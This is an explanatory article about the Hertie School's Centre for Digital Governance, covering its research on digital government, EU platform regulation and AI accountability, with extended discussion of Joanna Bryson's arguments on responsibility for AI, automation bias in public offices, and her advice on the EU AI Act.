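# The Hertie School's Centre for Digital Governance and its research on AI governance

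## What is the Centre for Digital Governance, and what does it study and teach?

The Centre for Digital Governance is a research centre at the Hertie School, a private, non-profit university in Berlin that teaches public policy and international affairs to postgraduates. Its researchers study how governments use digital technology and regulate the companies that supply it, and how the technology affects society. All of these topics include artificial intelligence (AI), though much of the Centre's work has little to do with it.

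The Hertie Foundation, a German charitable foundation, set up the Hertie School in 2003. Since 2018 the school has grouped much of its research into what it calls Centres of Competence. Its *Annual Report 2024 2025* lists six, covering digital governance, fundamental rights, sustainability, international security, European affairs and data science. AI research at the school extends beyond the Centre for Digital Governance. The Data Science Lab works on AI in public policy, and the Centre for Sustainability has researchers who apply machine learning to climate and transport problems.

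The Centre dates from 2019, and its founding director was Gerhard Hammerschmid, Professor of Public and Financial Management, who works on the digitalisation of public administration. In August 2023 the Hertie School (2023) announced that Daniela Stockmann, Professor of Digital Governance, would take over as director. Stockmann is a political scientist who came to Berlin from Leiden University in 2017 and studies both Europe's regulation of social media platforms and digital governance in China. The Hertie School's staff page *Prof. Daniela Stockmann, PhD* still listed Stockmann as director in April 2026. Hammerschmid stayed on as a member and leads some of the Centre's larger projects.

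According to the Hertie School's *Mission* page, the Centre's two directors come from the two disciplines it tries to combine. These are public management, which studies how government itself changes when it digitalises, and public policy, which studies regulation, ethics and relations between government and business.

### Three strands of research

The first strand is about government itself. The Hertie School describes the underlying problem as state capacity, meaning whether a government can deliver services, coordinate its own parts, regulate and analyse while under pressure to adopt new technology.

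Some of this work tests ideas that scholars of administration take for granted, such as the idea that digital technology is pushing governments toward "networked governance", in which public bodies work through partnerships and networks. Hammerschmid, Palaric and colleagues (2023), in *A shift in paradigm*, compared the first and most recent digitalisation strategies of eight European countries, including Estonia, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. They looked for signs of networked governance and two older doctrines: the traditional bureaucracy described by the sociologist Max Weber, with its hierarchy and fixed rules, and New Public Management, which brought business methods and performance targets into government from the 1980s. They dispute the claim that networks are becoming the dominant model. However, strategies are statements of intent, and offices may work quite differently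 in practice. Breaugh, Rackwitz and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing complexity*, looked more directly at practice by comparing how public bodies collaborate on national digital platforms and in smart-city networks.

Other work in this strand aims directly at reform. The Centre coordinated the Initiative for an Effective State, a cross-party effort under the patronage of Germany's president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier. Hammerschmid was its academic director, and four foundations funded it. The Hertie School writes that the initiative's recommendations went into the new federal government's coalition agreement. The coalition parties signed that agreement in May 2025 and the initiative published its final report in July, so any influence on the text must have come through its earlier work, such as its interim report that March.

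In July 2026, Germany's digital ministry funded a three-year project on modernising the state, which the Centre leads (Hertie School, 2026). The project will presumably examine the ministry's own reforms, which is a reason to read its findings with the funder in mind.

The second strand is the regulation of companies that provide digital services, above all social media platforms. Four laws of the European Union (EU) recur in it:

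- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, governs what organisations may do with personal data. They need a legal ground for using it, and people can ask to see, correct and in many cases delete what an organisation holds on them.
- The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services such as social networks and marketplaces. The largest, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess and report the risks of their services and open some data to researchers.
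- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest digital companies, which it calls gatekeepers, may use their market power. A gatekeeper may not, for instance, favour its own products over rivals' when it ranks search results.
- The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets duties that depend mainly on how risky a use of AI is. It bans a few uses, puts its main duties on "high-risk" AI in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, education or credit, and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many different tasks.

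The Centre studies these laws and convenes people who work on them. With Columbia World Projects, a Columbia University programme, it brought together over 80 experts from the United States and Europe to discuss what American policymakers could learn from the DSA and DMA. It also has a separate project on the early enforcement of the DMA with ARTICLE 19, a non-profit that campaigns for free expression. In 2025 the project's organisers called for papers on enforcement procedures, regulation in other jurisdictions, and interoperability, meaning the ability of rival services to work with one another.

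The third strand is about how digitalisation affects society and how to get good outcomes for human development, with a particular focus on AI, according to the annual report. The Centre's publications cover a much wider range of topics. The Centre has 103 items in the school's online repository: 41 journal articles, 23 working papers, 21 book chapters, and 18 others such as doctoral theses and books. Some report tests of how labels on AI-generated images affect viewers, or trace how regulators put the DSA into practice. Others are about China, including a working paper on how Chinese actors shape information inside the EU by producing and spreading it, influencing which topics get attention, and working within the Chinese diaspora.

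Some studies are only loosely connected with digital governance. In an online experiment with 922 participants, applicants chose whether to sit a live video interview that would decide a hiring bonus. Socially anxious applicants were much less willing to take part and more pessimistic about their chances. Those who went ahead performed no worse than others, and interviewers rated them no differently, so the disadvantage came from the decision not to interview. Egon Tripodi, an economist at the school, describes another experiment in the annual report. It paired nearly 1,000 Americans for short video conversations about political facts. Talking to someone from the other party reduced hostility, and the effect persisted three months later. Participants learned less than they could have because they did not trust what the other side knew.

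### Local government in France, Germany and the United Kingdom

A study comparing how local authorities digitalise in three countries with different administrative traditions is closer to the Centre's core work. The Centre for Digital Governance lists it among its research output. It covers who holds authority, how governments make digital policy, and what local administrations put in place, and it examines whether the countries' traditions still influence how they digitalise.

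The study finds a different model in each country. France's is centralised and coordinated. Germany's is fragmented across several levels of government, which fits a federal system in which the federation, sixteen states and the municipalities share authority. The United Kingdom's is centralised but "decoupled", with a strong centre that is only loosely connected to what councils do. All three governments nonetheless take a similar approach, relying on municipalities to take part voluntarily and offering them incentives to do so.

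The study rates the United Kingdom high on digital maturity, which means roughly how far an administration has moved its services and internal work onto digital systems. It rates Germany and France at medium and low levels. Within countries, the gap between well-equipped municipalities and the rest is growing.

This ranking is hard to reconcile with the view that local government needs better coordination. Britain leads even though its central government and councils are only loosely connected, while France's coordinated model does not put it first. But three countries are too few to show that the model of governance produced the result, because each model occurs only once and the countries differ in other ways. Size is an obvious alternative explanation. The United Kingdom has fewer than 400 principal local authorities, while Germany has nearly 11,000 municipalities and France nearly 35,000,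 many of them villages. A large British council can employ its own digital staff, but a commune of 300 people cannot. Voluntary schemes may well widen this gap, since the municipalities with staff free to fill in the application are likely to be the ones that need help least.

Hammerschmid and Thurid Hustedt, Professor of Public Administration and Management, lead a project at the Centre on "digital administrative culture" in Germany. The Hertie School (2026) introduced it by observing that Germany still lags far behind other advanced economies after years of effort and substantial investment. The project's premise is that if structures explain only part of this lag, the habits of the people working within them might explain some of the rest. The researchers plan case studies, interviews and surveys, and one of their questions is whether such a culture can be measured. Stiftung Mercator,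 a German foundation, is providing €1.05 million for the project over 36 months from February 2026.

*Digitalkultur in der Verwaltung* ("Digital culture in public administration"), a 2026 German-language working paper from the Centre, discusses how to measure digital culture. It defines the term as a way of looking at an organisation's ordinary culture once digitalisation has changed its working conditions, rather than as a separate kind of culture or staff's ability to use software. Researchers can study that culture at three levels: the practices and objects a visitor could see, the values the organisation holds, and the underlying assumptions, which staff may never put into words. Values are fairly easy to ask about in a survey, but assumptions are harder to identify, which is presumably one reason to combine surveys with interviews and case studies.

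The paper also cautions against adopting the culture of technology firms wholesale. A public office has to follow the law, account for its decisions and respect democratic limits, so it must adapt digital values and practices to those obligations. One tension the paper identifies is who remains answerable when digital systems steer administrative work.

### Joanna Bryson and the teaching on AI

Joanna Bryson, the Centre's best-known voice on AI, specialises in that question as it applies to AI. She has been Professor of Ethics and Technology at the school since February 2020, after more than seventeen years in the computer science department at the University of Bath in England. She has a master's degree in AI and a research degree in psychology from Edinburgh, and a doctorate in computer science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In her curriculum vitae of June 2025, she also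 lists work on ideas for the LEGO robot kit that became Mindstorms, and research on learning in primates at Harvard. In 2017 Bryson, Aylin Caliskan and Arvind Narayanan published a well-known paper showing that software which learns the meanings of words from ordinary text also picks up human biases. She had already helped to write the Principles of Robotics, five rules published in Britain in 2011 that treat robots as tools and place responsibility on people. In 2020 Germany chose her as one of its first nine experts for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, and from January 2021 she was one of two founding co-chairs of its subcommittee on AI governance. Bryson has since argued at length that only humans can answer for what AI does, and has advised European lawmakers on the AI Act.

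These are Bryson's positions, and colleagues at the Centre are free to hold others. The Hertie School states on the Centre's blog that the views there belong to the individual author and do not necessarily reflect those of the Centre.

Bryson's main course on AI, "Governance and Politics of Artificial Intelligence", is part of the school's regular master's teaching. It began in spring 2020, Bryson's first term, with the data scientist Slava Jankin as co-teacher. Bryson has taught it alone since autumn 2021 and lists it for both the spring and autumn terms of 2023, 2024 and 2025. A second course, "The Science and Ethics of Intelligent Technology Policy", began in autumn 2024. A third, "Individual and Collective Intelligence: Insights from Biology and Technology", ran four times between 2020 and 2024 and is closer to Bryson's earlier research on animal and artificial minds. Students on the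 executive master's programme, which is designed for people in mid-career, could take "Ethics and Governance of Digital Technology" each autumn from 2020 to 2022.

The most practical item on the list is a project course, "Detecting Market Dominance and Emerging Digital Sectors". Bryson taught it in the springs of 2021 and 2022 with Helena Malikova of the European Commission's competition department, which investigates companies that abuse their market power. Students were working on how to identify dominant digital companies while lawmakers were deciding which companies the DMA should cover. The Commission had proposed the law in December 2020, and the European Parliament and the member states agreed on its content in March 2022.

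## Who should answer for what an AI system does?

Bryson argues that people should answer for what an AI system does, either personally or through the companies and public bodies they run, and that the system itself never can. She first developed this view as a legal argument. In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics that asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" with a duty to make good any damage they caused. Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Tom Grant, published a paper against the idea the same year.

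A legal person is anything to which a legal system gives rights and duties. Most are human beings, but companies count too, and New Zealand has given the status to a river. Because lawmakers can give it to almost anything, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant judged legal personhood for robots by whether it would help the people the law already protects, not by how closely robots resemble human beings. They expected it to hurt those people.

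One danger of making robots legal persons was that people would use them to avoid liability. The warning example was the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to corner the world market for tin. When the price collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts, and in 1989 Britain's highest court found no rule that would let the creditors recover the money from the member states. An electronic person could give its owner the same protection. The other danger was a robot for which no person was answerable. The law could require its maker to put money in an account for victims, but once the account was empty, a court would have nothing left to take and could not imprison the robot as it could a bankrupt human.

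The three conceded that, with very careful planning, someone might find a way to hold robots to their legal duties. Bryson's later statements are more absolute. The US states of Idaho, in 2022, and Utah, in 2024, passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, as well as to animals and features of the environment. This is the direction she wanted, though the states did not necessarily act for her reasons.

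### Why a penalty needs a person

Bryson (2018) made the argument most plainly in *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, a reply to a correspondent who asked how to keep electronic persons accountable. Bryson holds that the law mainly keeps order, by making the penalties for wrongdoing clear enough to deter people, though many people think it exists to compensate victims. But penalties only deter someone who minds them. A programmer can easily write a line of code that says "Don't put me in jail!", but it will have nothing like the force of a person's dread of losing social standing and years of a short life.

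Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that someone can remove any aversion engineers build into software. Human aversions are permanent and affect everything a person does. Software that responds to incentives can later stop doing so because its developer, its operator or an intruder has altered it or wiped the relevant memory. An entity that can answer for its conduct must also understand its duties and negotiate over them. Many social animals have lasting aversions, and some AI systems can arguably understand a legal text, but only adult humans have both capacities.

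So the penalty has to reach people. The same is true for companies, which have no feelings. Bryson thinks corporate personhood works only to the extent that the people in control suffer when the company does wrong. Whoever chooses to let an AI system run on its own should pay the fine or go to jail. In an interview for InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency*, she held the whole company liable and resisted placing the liability on individual programmers. She compared the company to a carmaker, which answers to the customer for a faulty part and may then recover the money from its supplier.

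These two positions need some reconciling. A large company can pay a fine that its managers hardly notice, so if the law is meant to deter, company liability works only when the penalty affects whoever made the decision. Bryson's practical proposal helps identify that person. It would have companies document how they built and trained a system, and have the system log what it perceived and decided. Investigators could then use the logs as evidence against the executives, as they use a firm's account books.

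The premise about the purpose of law is the easiest to doubt, because victims want compensation, and compulsory insurance can pay them whether or not it deters anyone. That is a good argument for insurance, but it gives little reason to create electronic persons, since lawmakers can require the owner to buy the policy.

In 2004, Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, and Jeff Sanders, a computer scientist, separated moral agency from responsibility. They argued that software can be the source of good or bad acts, and that people can respond by monitoring, modifying, disconnecting or deleting it without supposing that it is responsible in the way a person is. Schmitz and Bryson object that these measures are takedowns of the kind any cybersecurity team carries out. People also swat flies without thinking of them as moral agents. The disagreement is largely about terminology, as Schmitz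 and Bryson partly admit, because both sides leave humans in charge of the software. Schmitz and Bryson worry about how the language sounds. If a ministry announces that it has disciplined its chatbot, the public may conclude that somebody has answered for the mistake.

### Does AI have interests of its own?

AI's inability to bear punishment does not show that it has no interests. Babies cannot answer for what they do, but adults still owe them care. Philosophers therefore distinguish moral agents from moral patients. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson (2026) defines moral agents as those whom a society considers responsible for their actions, and moral patients as those for whom its agents are responsible. She illustrates the difference with parrots, which have social lives and can take part in the moral life of a household but will never take part in human law.

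The same set of slides has a grid that sorts things by two tests:

| | Unique and vulnerable | Not unique, or not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Can know and carry out the law** | Most humans, many corporations | Shell companies, intelligent legal systems |
| **Cannot do so** | Animals, humans without the mental capacity, badly designed AI | Most artefacts |

Rights and obligations belong with the top left of the grid, and welfare with the bottom left. "Badly designed AI" appears beside the animals. Bryson's example is a system with no autosave, whose loss would be as final as an animal's death, whereas anyone can restore a system that has a backup. She therefore does not rule out that AI could have a claim on human care, but she has held since at least 2010 that engineers should avoid building AI that has one.

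The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long think the possibility already calls for preparation. They argue that people should give some moral consideration to anything with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems could meet that test by 2030. Schmitz and Bryson mention them only in passing, as part of a debate they consider too preoccupied with consciousness and pain, for which there is no agreed measure. They say responsibility doesn't depend on either. That may well be right, but Sebo and Long were writing about what humans might owe to AI, and the argument about deterrence doesn't settle that question. Bryson's advice to engineers does address it, as long as companies follow the advice. If a company builds a system with interests anyway, the owner's ability to edit or delete the system would seem to make its position worse.

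Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, holds that moral status comes from relationships, so people owe care to whatever they have come to treat as deserving it. Schmitz and Bryson accept that this is plausibly how people already assign moral status to AI. They reject it as the standard because companies design the voices and faces that people respond to, and a large enough advertising budget could then buy moral status for a product. This objection is strong, but popular feeling is also a poor guide in the opposite case, since a company that would rather not owe its systems anything can design them to seem as lifeless as possible.

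### Bureaucracy and the Moral Agency Framework

Chris Schmitz is a doctoral student in public administration at the Centre. Bryson (2026) writes in *Posts in 2026* that the joint paper began when he noticed that her theory of moral agency had much in common with Weber's theory of bureaucracy. In Weber's ideal office, the hierarchy, rules and written records let an outsider find out who decided what.

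In Schmitz and Bryson's account, a public bureaucracy has two aims, legitimacy and stewardship. Legitimacy means faithfully carrying out the laws that elected representatives have passed. Stewardship means keeping the state and society stable well beyond the next election. Both depend on officials being human. Officials give up much of their freedom to act on private convictions for the sake of legitimacy, and in return they get secure careers and protection from blame as long as they follow the rules. This bargain holds because they care about their jobs. But officials need some of that freedom for stewardship, because no rulebook covers every case and officials with different moral outlooks correct one another and sometimes question an order.

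The aims can conflict. An office that implements new laws faster may be less able to slow down a reckless government. Schmitz and Bryson think public bodies rarely have to trade one aim for the other in practice, because most are inefficient enough to improve on one without doing worse on the other.

AI can damage an office by creating what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink, a gap in responsibility that nobody notices because people have wrongly treated the AI system as the one responsible. An example is an official telling an applicant that "the system decided". Schmitz and Bryson argue that ethics sinks result from the design of both the software and the office around it, and that an office that allows for them is negligent.

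They compare AI to the institution's own structure rather than to a mere tool. A hammer has one purpose and does nothing until someone picks it up, while current AI systems are general-purpose and can carry out a series of steps unprompted. Rules, forms and precedents shape what an official decides, and the official can cite them to defend a decision, but nobody would hold the form responsible. They argue that AI should likewise serve as the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of the office, adding to its strength while people direct it.

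The framework sets three conditions for bringing AI into a public body:

1. The office keeps clear and just human lines of accountability for every decision that AI affects.
2. Staff can verify that the system is working correctly.
3. The office introduces AI only where it harms neither legitimacy nor stewardship.

### An illustration: refusing a benefit

Suppose a city's benefits office uses a language model to read applications and draft refusal letters. American states are close to doing this. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that some are introducing chatbots to answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and that Florida's 2027 budget includes an AI system to check eligibility for food stamps.

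The first condition, that a named caseworker signs each refusal and can overturn the draft, is not enough. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human overseer who absorbs the blame for a system they could not control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A caseworker with ninety seconds per file is in this position. Schmitz and Bryson address the problem by requiring that the responsible person have real discretion as well as something to lose. In this office, then, the manager who set the ninety seconds should answer for hasty refusals, and so should whoever bought the model and approved its settings. These people are easy to overlook, and *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) lists the movement of discretion to less visible places among the risks of such systems.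 Schmitz and Bryson agree that rules and good design only make it possible to allocate blame fairly, so someone still has to allocate it.

To meet the second condition, each draft would state the rule it relies on and point to the evidence, such as a payslip showing income above the limit. The caseworker can check that in a minute, but omissions are much harder to spot. If the model missed a letter about a disability that would have changed the result, the draft would still look sound, and only someone who read the whole file would find the mistake. The office would therefore need to test the model on old cases with known answers and have staff work through a random sample of new files from scratch.

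The third condition concerns the effect on the office as a whole. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites an estimate that 44% of food stamp denials in the United States are incorrect, so a model that applied the rules more accurately might improve the office's legitimacy by bringing its decisions closer to the law. But stewardship would suffer if the city then dismissed half its caseworkers, because those who remained might be unable to cope if claims rose suddenly or the supplier withdrew the product.

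The city would also lose some of its caseworkers' differences in outlook. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has warned that if the same AI system replaces the judgement of many officials, the moral variety that stewardship depends on disappears. Schmitz and Bryson largely accept this objection, and add that the AI may be biased towards its provider's interests. They propose keeping enough staff, and enough variety among them.

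Variation between human decision-makers can also harm people. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, a simulation study, cites the case of a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami who was almost 17 times more likely to be allowed to stay with the most lenient judge in the building than with the strictest. In the simulations, algorithmic advice removed this kind of inconsistency, but when the advice was heavily biased, its consistency led to worse outcomes than equally biased human advice did. Whether an office should worry about losing variation seems to depend on how good the algorithm's advice is, which again raises the question of whether staff can judge its quality.

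### Can officials check the machine's work?

Nobody fully understands the inner workings of a large AI model, but Schmitz and Bryson argue that nobody needs to. They say it is enough to evaluate a system functionally, by checking from its inputs and outputs whether it does its job. For example, if a system highlights the points on which two documents disagree, a human can read both documents and see whether it got them right. They conclude that functional evaluation is "always feasible" as long as bureaucracies take in laws that people can read and produce results that people can understand. The AI Act, which regulates AI largely as a product, also requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

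The obvious difficulty with Schmitz and Bryson's claim about checking is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. They discuss it as a threat to officials' discretion but do not consider how it affects that claim.

In the most relevant recent experiment, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026, *LLMs in social services*) gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamp rules. A control group worked alone and got 49% right. The researchers showed the others a chatbot's suggestion beside each question and set in advance how many suggestions were wrong. Chatbots that were right at least 96% of the time raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, and even those right only 53% to 73% of the time raised it by 8 points.

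The caseworkers were nonetheless bad at telling good suggestions from bad ones. On easy questions, which the control group mostly got right, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds. On hard questions, caseworkers often rejected correct advice, scoring only 65% when every suggestion was right. The control group scored 22% on the hard questions, about what guessing would produce. Someone who would otherwise be guessing probably could not verify an answer by looking at it.

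There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to government. First, these caseworkers help people apply and have to know a dozen or more programmes, whereas the officials who decide on applications specialise. Second, the researchers asked participants not to look anything up. An official with the policy manual open would presumably do better, but checking it would take up some of the time the chatbot was meant to save.

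Officials at work can also rely too little on an algorithm. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where child welfare staff discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. In some meetings, staff could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years. They paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored middling ones, and explained away those that differed from their own opinion. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. An earlier experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants found no automation bias either. However, it took place shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made participants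 unusually wary.

This is some comfort to anyone who fears that officials will obey machines blindly, but it gives less support to functional evaluation. The Colorado staff assessed the score by whether it matched their own judgment, which does not test whether it works, and they could not have tested it in the meeting. About 35% of children with the highest possible score would be removed from home within two years, so a single score is neither right nor wrong when it is given. Analysts can check such a tool only by following hundreds of children over time. Schmitz and Bryson's argument moves too quickly from the output being easy to read to the official in the room being able to verify it.

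Studies in other settings suggest when checking fails. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In those four, experts did tasks from their own field, while many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. But experts can still be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a mistaken AI suggestion when doing so took extra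 work.

That last result is a problem for the benefits office, because the worst mistakes may take the most work to find. Researchers working with a large Canadian child welfare agency tested whether language models could pick out the case notes that were relevant to a family's goals. The models could not do this correctly, and they did worst on the more complex cases, according to *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026).

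One remedy is to have staff form their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this result from a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. A benefits office could copy this by having caseworkers record a provisional decision before they open the AI's draft. This would lose much of the time saved, so a sensible compromise might be to do it for all complicated cases and a sample of the others. Functional evaluation is therefore feasible in many offices, but it needs its own staff and budget. An office that relies on caseworkers glancing at the output has not met the second condition.

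### Human control of military AI

*Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary* (Bryson, 2026), a chapter for a NATO book series, extends Bryson's argument to the armed forces, since time is even shorter in war. The chapter grew out of a talk in May 2025. She wrote it to help the United States, the EU and other NATO members and partners cooperate, by persuading them that human control is achievable and by comparing the strengths of the American and European approaches. According to the Hertie School's *Human-centred control of AI is both possible and necessary* (2026), she also discusses recent apparent failures of control and concludes that AI in international security must follow ethical rules that humans make and safeguard.

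Bryson has long thought that the obstacles are mostly political. *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (Bryson and Theodorou, 2019) described the legal and technical problems of control as fairly well understood, and said the real difficulty was finding the will to assign accountability and maintain it. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that design is also a problem. It calls the standard safeguard, that no machine may use lethal force without human approval, the wrong answer because it is far too late in the process by the time an AI system requests approval for a particular strike. This criticism is compatible with Bryson's view that responsibility reaches back to whoever chose to deploy the system. But it is a reason not to treat a final human signature as control, for much the same reason as in the benefits office.

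The chapter also contains what Bryson calls "fairly direct language" about NATO's electoral autocracies, member states that still hold elections but whose rulers face few real checks. These states are a hard case for her whole approach because, in the Moral Agency Framework, every line of accountability ends with elected officials. If those officials no longer answer to anyone, a well-documented and obedient bureaucracy makes them more powerful. Schmitz and Bryson acknowledge this danger and suggest that governments may need to test in advance whether a hostile successor or an invader could quickly turn their AI systems against the constitution.

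## How did Bryson try to shape the EU AI Act, and was the advice sound?

Bryson commented on nearly every stage of the AI Act, starting before the Commission had drafted it. The fullest source is Bryson's own account, *From Definition to Regulation* (Bryson, 2025), in which Bryson describes advising on the law and calls the result "rock-solid". The paper began as a conference talk and appeared in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, a collection edited by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025). It is candid and often funny, but it relies on memory, and only Bryson's word supports its claims of influence.

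### From a blog post to the final negotiations

After Bryson spoke at an EU technology conference in December 2018, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who chaired the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, asked her for a short list of points on regulation. Bryson (2019) posted the list online the next month as *A smart bureaucrat's guide to AI regulation*. Its main practical advice is to keep records that make it possible to trace responsibility. Developers should log, among other things, who changed which line of code and why, and where their software libraries and training data came from. They should also protect these logs from tampering. Logs of a live system contain a lot of personal information, so operators should delete them as soon as they safely can.

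Bryson writes that much of this influenced the expert group's final document. That is possible, but the group's draft guidelines, published in December 2018, already called for AI systems to be traceable and auditable. Most good software engineers would have given similar advice.

She then answered two public consultations, one in February 2019 on the group's guidelines and one in June 2020 on the Commission's White Paper on AI. The Commission counted 1,215 contributions to the second, so a single reply would normally carry little weight. But Bryson also had a contact in the German government. Michael Schönstein, a Hertie School graduate who worked on AI policy at the labour ministry, took her to lunch soon after she started work in Berlin in February 2020. According to Bryson's chapter, he took her documents into the negotiations, and Germany "basically backed my recommendations". She adds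 that the ideas were mostly other people's and that her part was to filter them. For example, she told lawyers that data does not program itself into a machine, because people choose the data, the algorithm and the tests.

Bryson lost this route when a new coalition put the liberal FDP in charge of digital policy. In the chapter, she dates the election to 2020, but Germany voted in September 2021. She also describes her partnership with Meeri Haataja, who runs the Finnish AI governance company Saidot, as a lucky replacement for the lost access. But the two had published a paper on the Act's costs in August 2021, before the vote.

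Their main commentary, *Reflections on the EU's AI Act* (Haataja and Bryson, 2022), came out the following March. That month Bryson published an essay in *Wired* on how to define AI, after a 90-minute phone argument with a German official. She recalls that people in the Commission and in several parties in the European Parliament thanked her for it. In spring 2023 the pair assessed Parliament's draft in *The European Parliament's AI Regulation* (Haataja and Bryson, 2023), hoping to influence the final negotiations. Bryson released *Human Experience and AI Regulation* (Bryson, 2024) early and unedited because people were still arguing about the Act at the last minute.

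### What became of the recommendations

Bryson writes that lawmakers did almost everything the 2022 paper had asked for. She was comparing the paper with Parliament's draft. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 gives a more mixed picture:

| Request in 2022 | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| Call organisations that use AI "deployers", so that nobody confuses them with end users | Adopted |
| Drop the impossible standard for training data | Adopted: data must be free of errors as far as possible |
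| Clarify how the Act fits with the GDPR | Largely adopted |
| Define AI by its applications, not its techniques | Partly adopted |
| Let diligence rise gradually with risk | Fixed levels remain |
| Decide whether to ban or to regulate live face recognition by police | A ban with exceptions |
| Make public authorities liable to fines | Each member state decides |

A match between Bryson's requests and the final Act does not prove that Bryson influenced it. The EU's data protection authorities, for instance, had also asked for clarity about the GDPR.

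The last row shows what is probably the most serious loss. Haataja and Bryson had called this loophole "simply unacceptable", because many of the banned and high-risk uses are in the public sector. A police force that misuses a system may face no fine, even though the company that sold the system can be fined for its part.

### What counts as AI?

The Commission's 2021 draft defined AI as software that produced outputs for human purposes and was developed with any of several listed techniques, including machine learning, statistics and "logic-based" methods. In *More Than Meets The AI*, a paper for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) objected that this covered most software and wanted a narrower definition. They imagined a school that uses a simple Excel macro to check whether applicants live in its catchment area. Because the macro uses logic and affects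 access to education, the school would need a risk management system, automatic logs and a formal assessment.

Bryson wanted a broad definition of AI that could include even an Excel macro. Haataja and Bryson argued that anything that might make a life-changing decision needs the same diligence, whether it runs on "Excel macros, large language models, or steam-punk clockwork". An applicant who is refused a loan needs an explanation just as much in each case. A narrow definition would also encourage companies to pick an obscure technique or insist that their product was not intelligent. According to the Hertie School's summary, the Wired essay raised a related concern that restricting the term to "complex" machine learning could leave systems without oversight.

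Article 3 of the final Act falls between the two. It lists no techniques and covers machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. But the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act doesn't cover the school's macro.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme is a good argument against that exclusion. The government used software to spread people's annual income evenly across the year, then relied on the result to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The Act's definition would probably not cover this kind of arithmetic. So Bryson was right that simple software can do great harm. But Barczentewicz and Mueller were right about the school, which does not need a full compliance programme to look up a postcode. A very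 broad definition only makes sense if the duties are lighter for small and simple systems. Bryson asked for that too, but without it the narrower definition was probably the safer choice.

### What would compliance cost?

Bryson recalls that an American think tank put the cost at about €2 million per company per year, and that Haataja calculated between €80,000 and €200,000. Bryson seems to have misremembered the first number. The Center for Data Innovation put the cost at up to €400,000 for one high-risk product at a business with a turnover of €10 million, or about 40% of the business's profits, and this is also the figure the Center's critics disputed at the time.

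The Center also estimated that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion over five years. *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), from the Center's parent organisation, ITIF, notes that its analysis leaves out harder-to-measure losses such as investment that never happens.

The numbers came from a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS had carried out for the Commission with two partners, and CEPS objected to how the Center had used them. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the Center applied a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI. CEPS had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, and the full 17% applied only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work. The Center probably reached €400,000 by adding a year's maintenance, at €71,400, to CEPS's highest estimate for setting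 up a quality management system (a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting products), which was €330,000. CEPS's lowest estimate for setup was €193,000, and later products cost less once the system exists.

Much of the argument was about whether to count this system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff told reporters that including it would be "misleading" because most companies making such AI already had one. Barczentewicz and Mueller replied that this ignored new companies, which have to build one from scratch. Mueller also told Tech Monitor that if firms were already doing the work, there was less need for a law. A Commission spokesperson answered that people's rights and safety could not depend on companies' goodwill.

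In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson looked at costs for individual organisations and pointed out that the Commission had left out some categories of cost that the CEPS study included. Bryson's chapter does not break down the range of €80,000 to €200,000. Its upper end is roughly the low end of CEPS's estimate for a new quality management system, so a start-up with no procedures in place would probably pay more than Bryson remembers. An established medical device maker might pay much less than the Center warned. The Commission's impact assessment put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus several thousand for verification, although Bryson writes that the Commission expected no costs for a well-run company.

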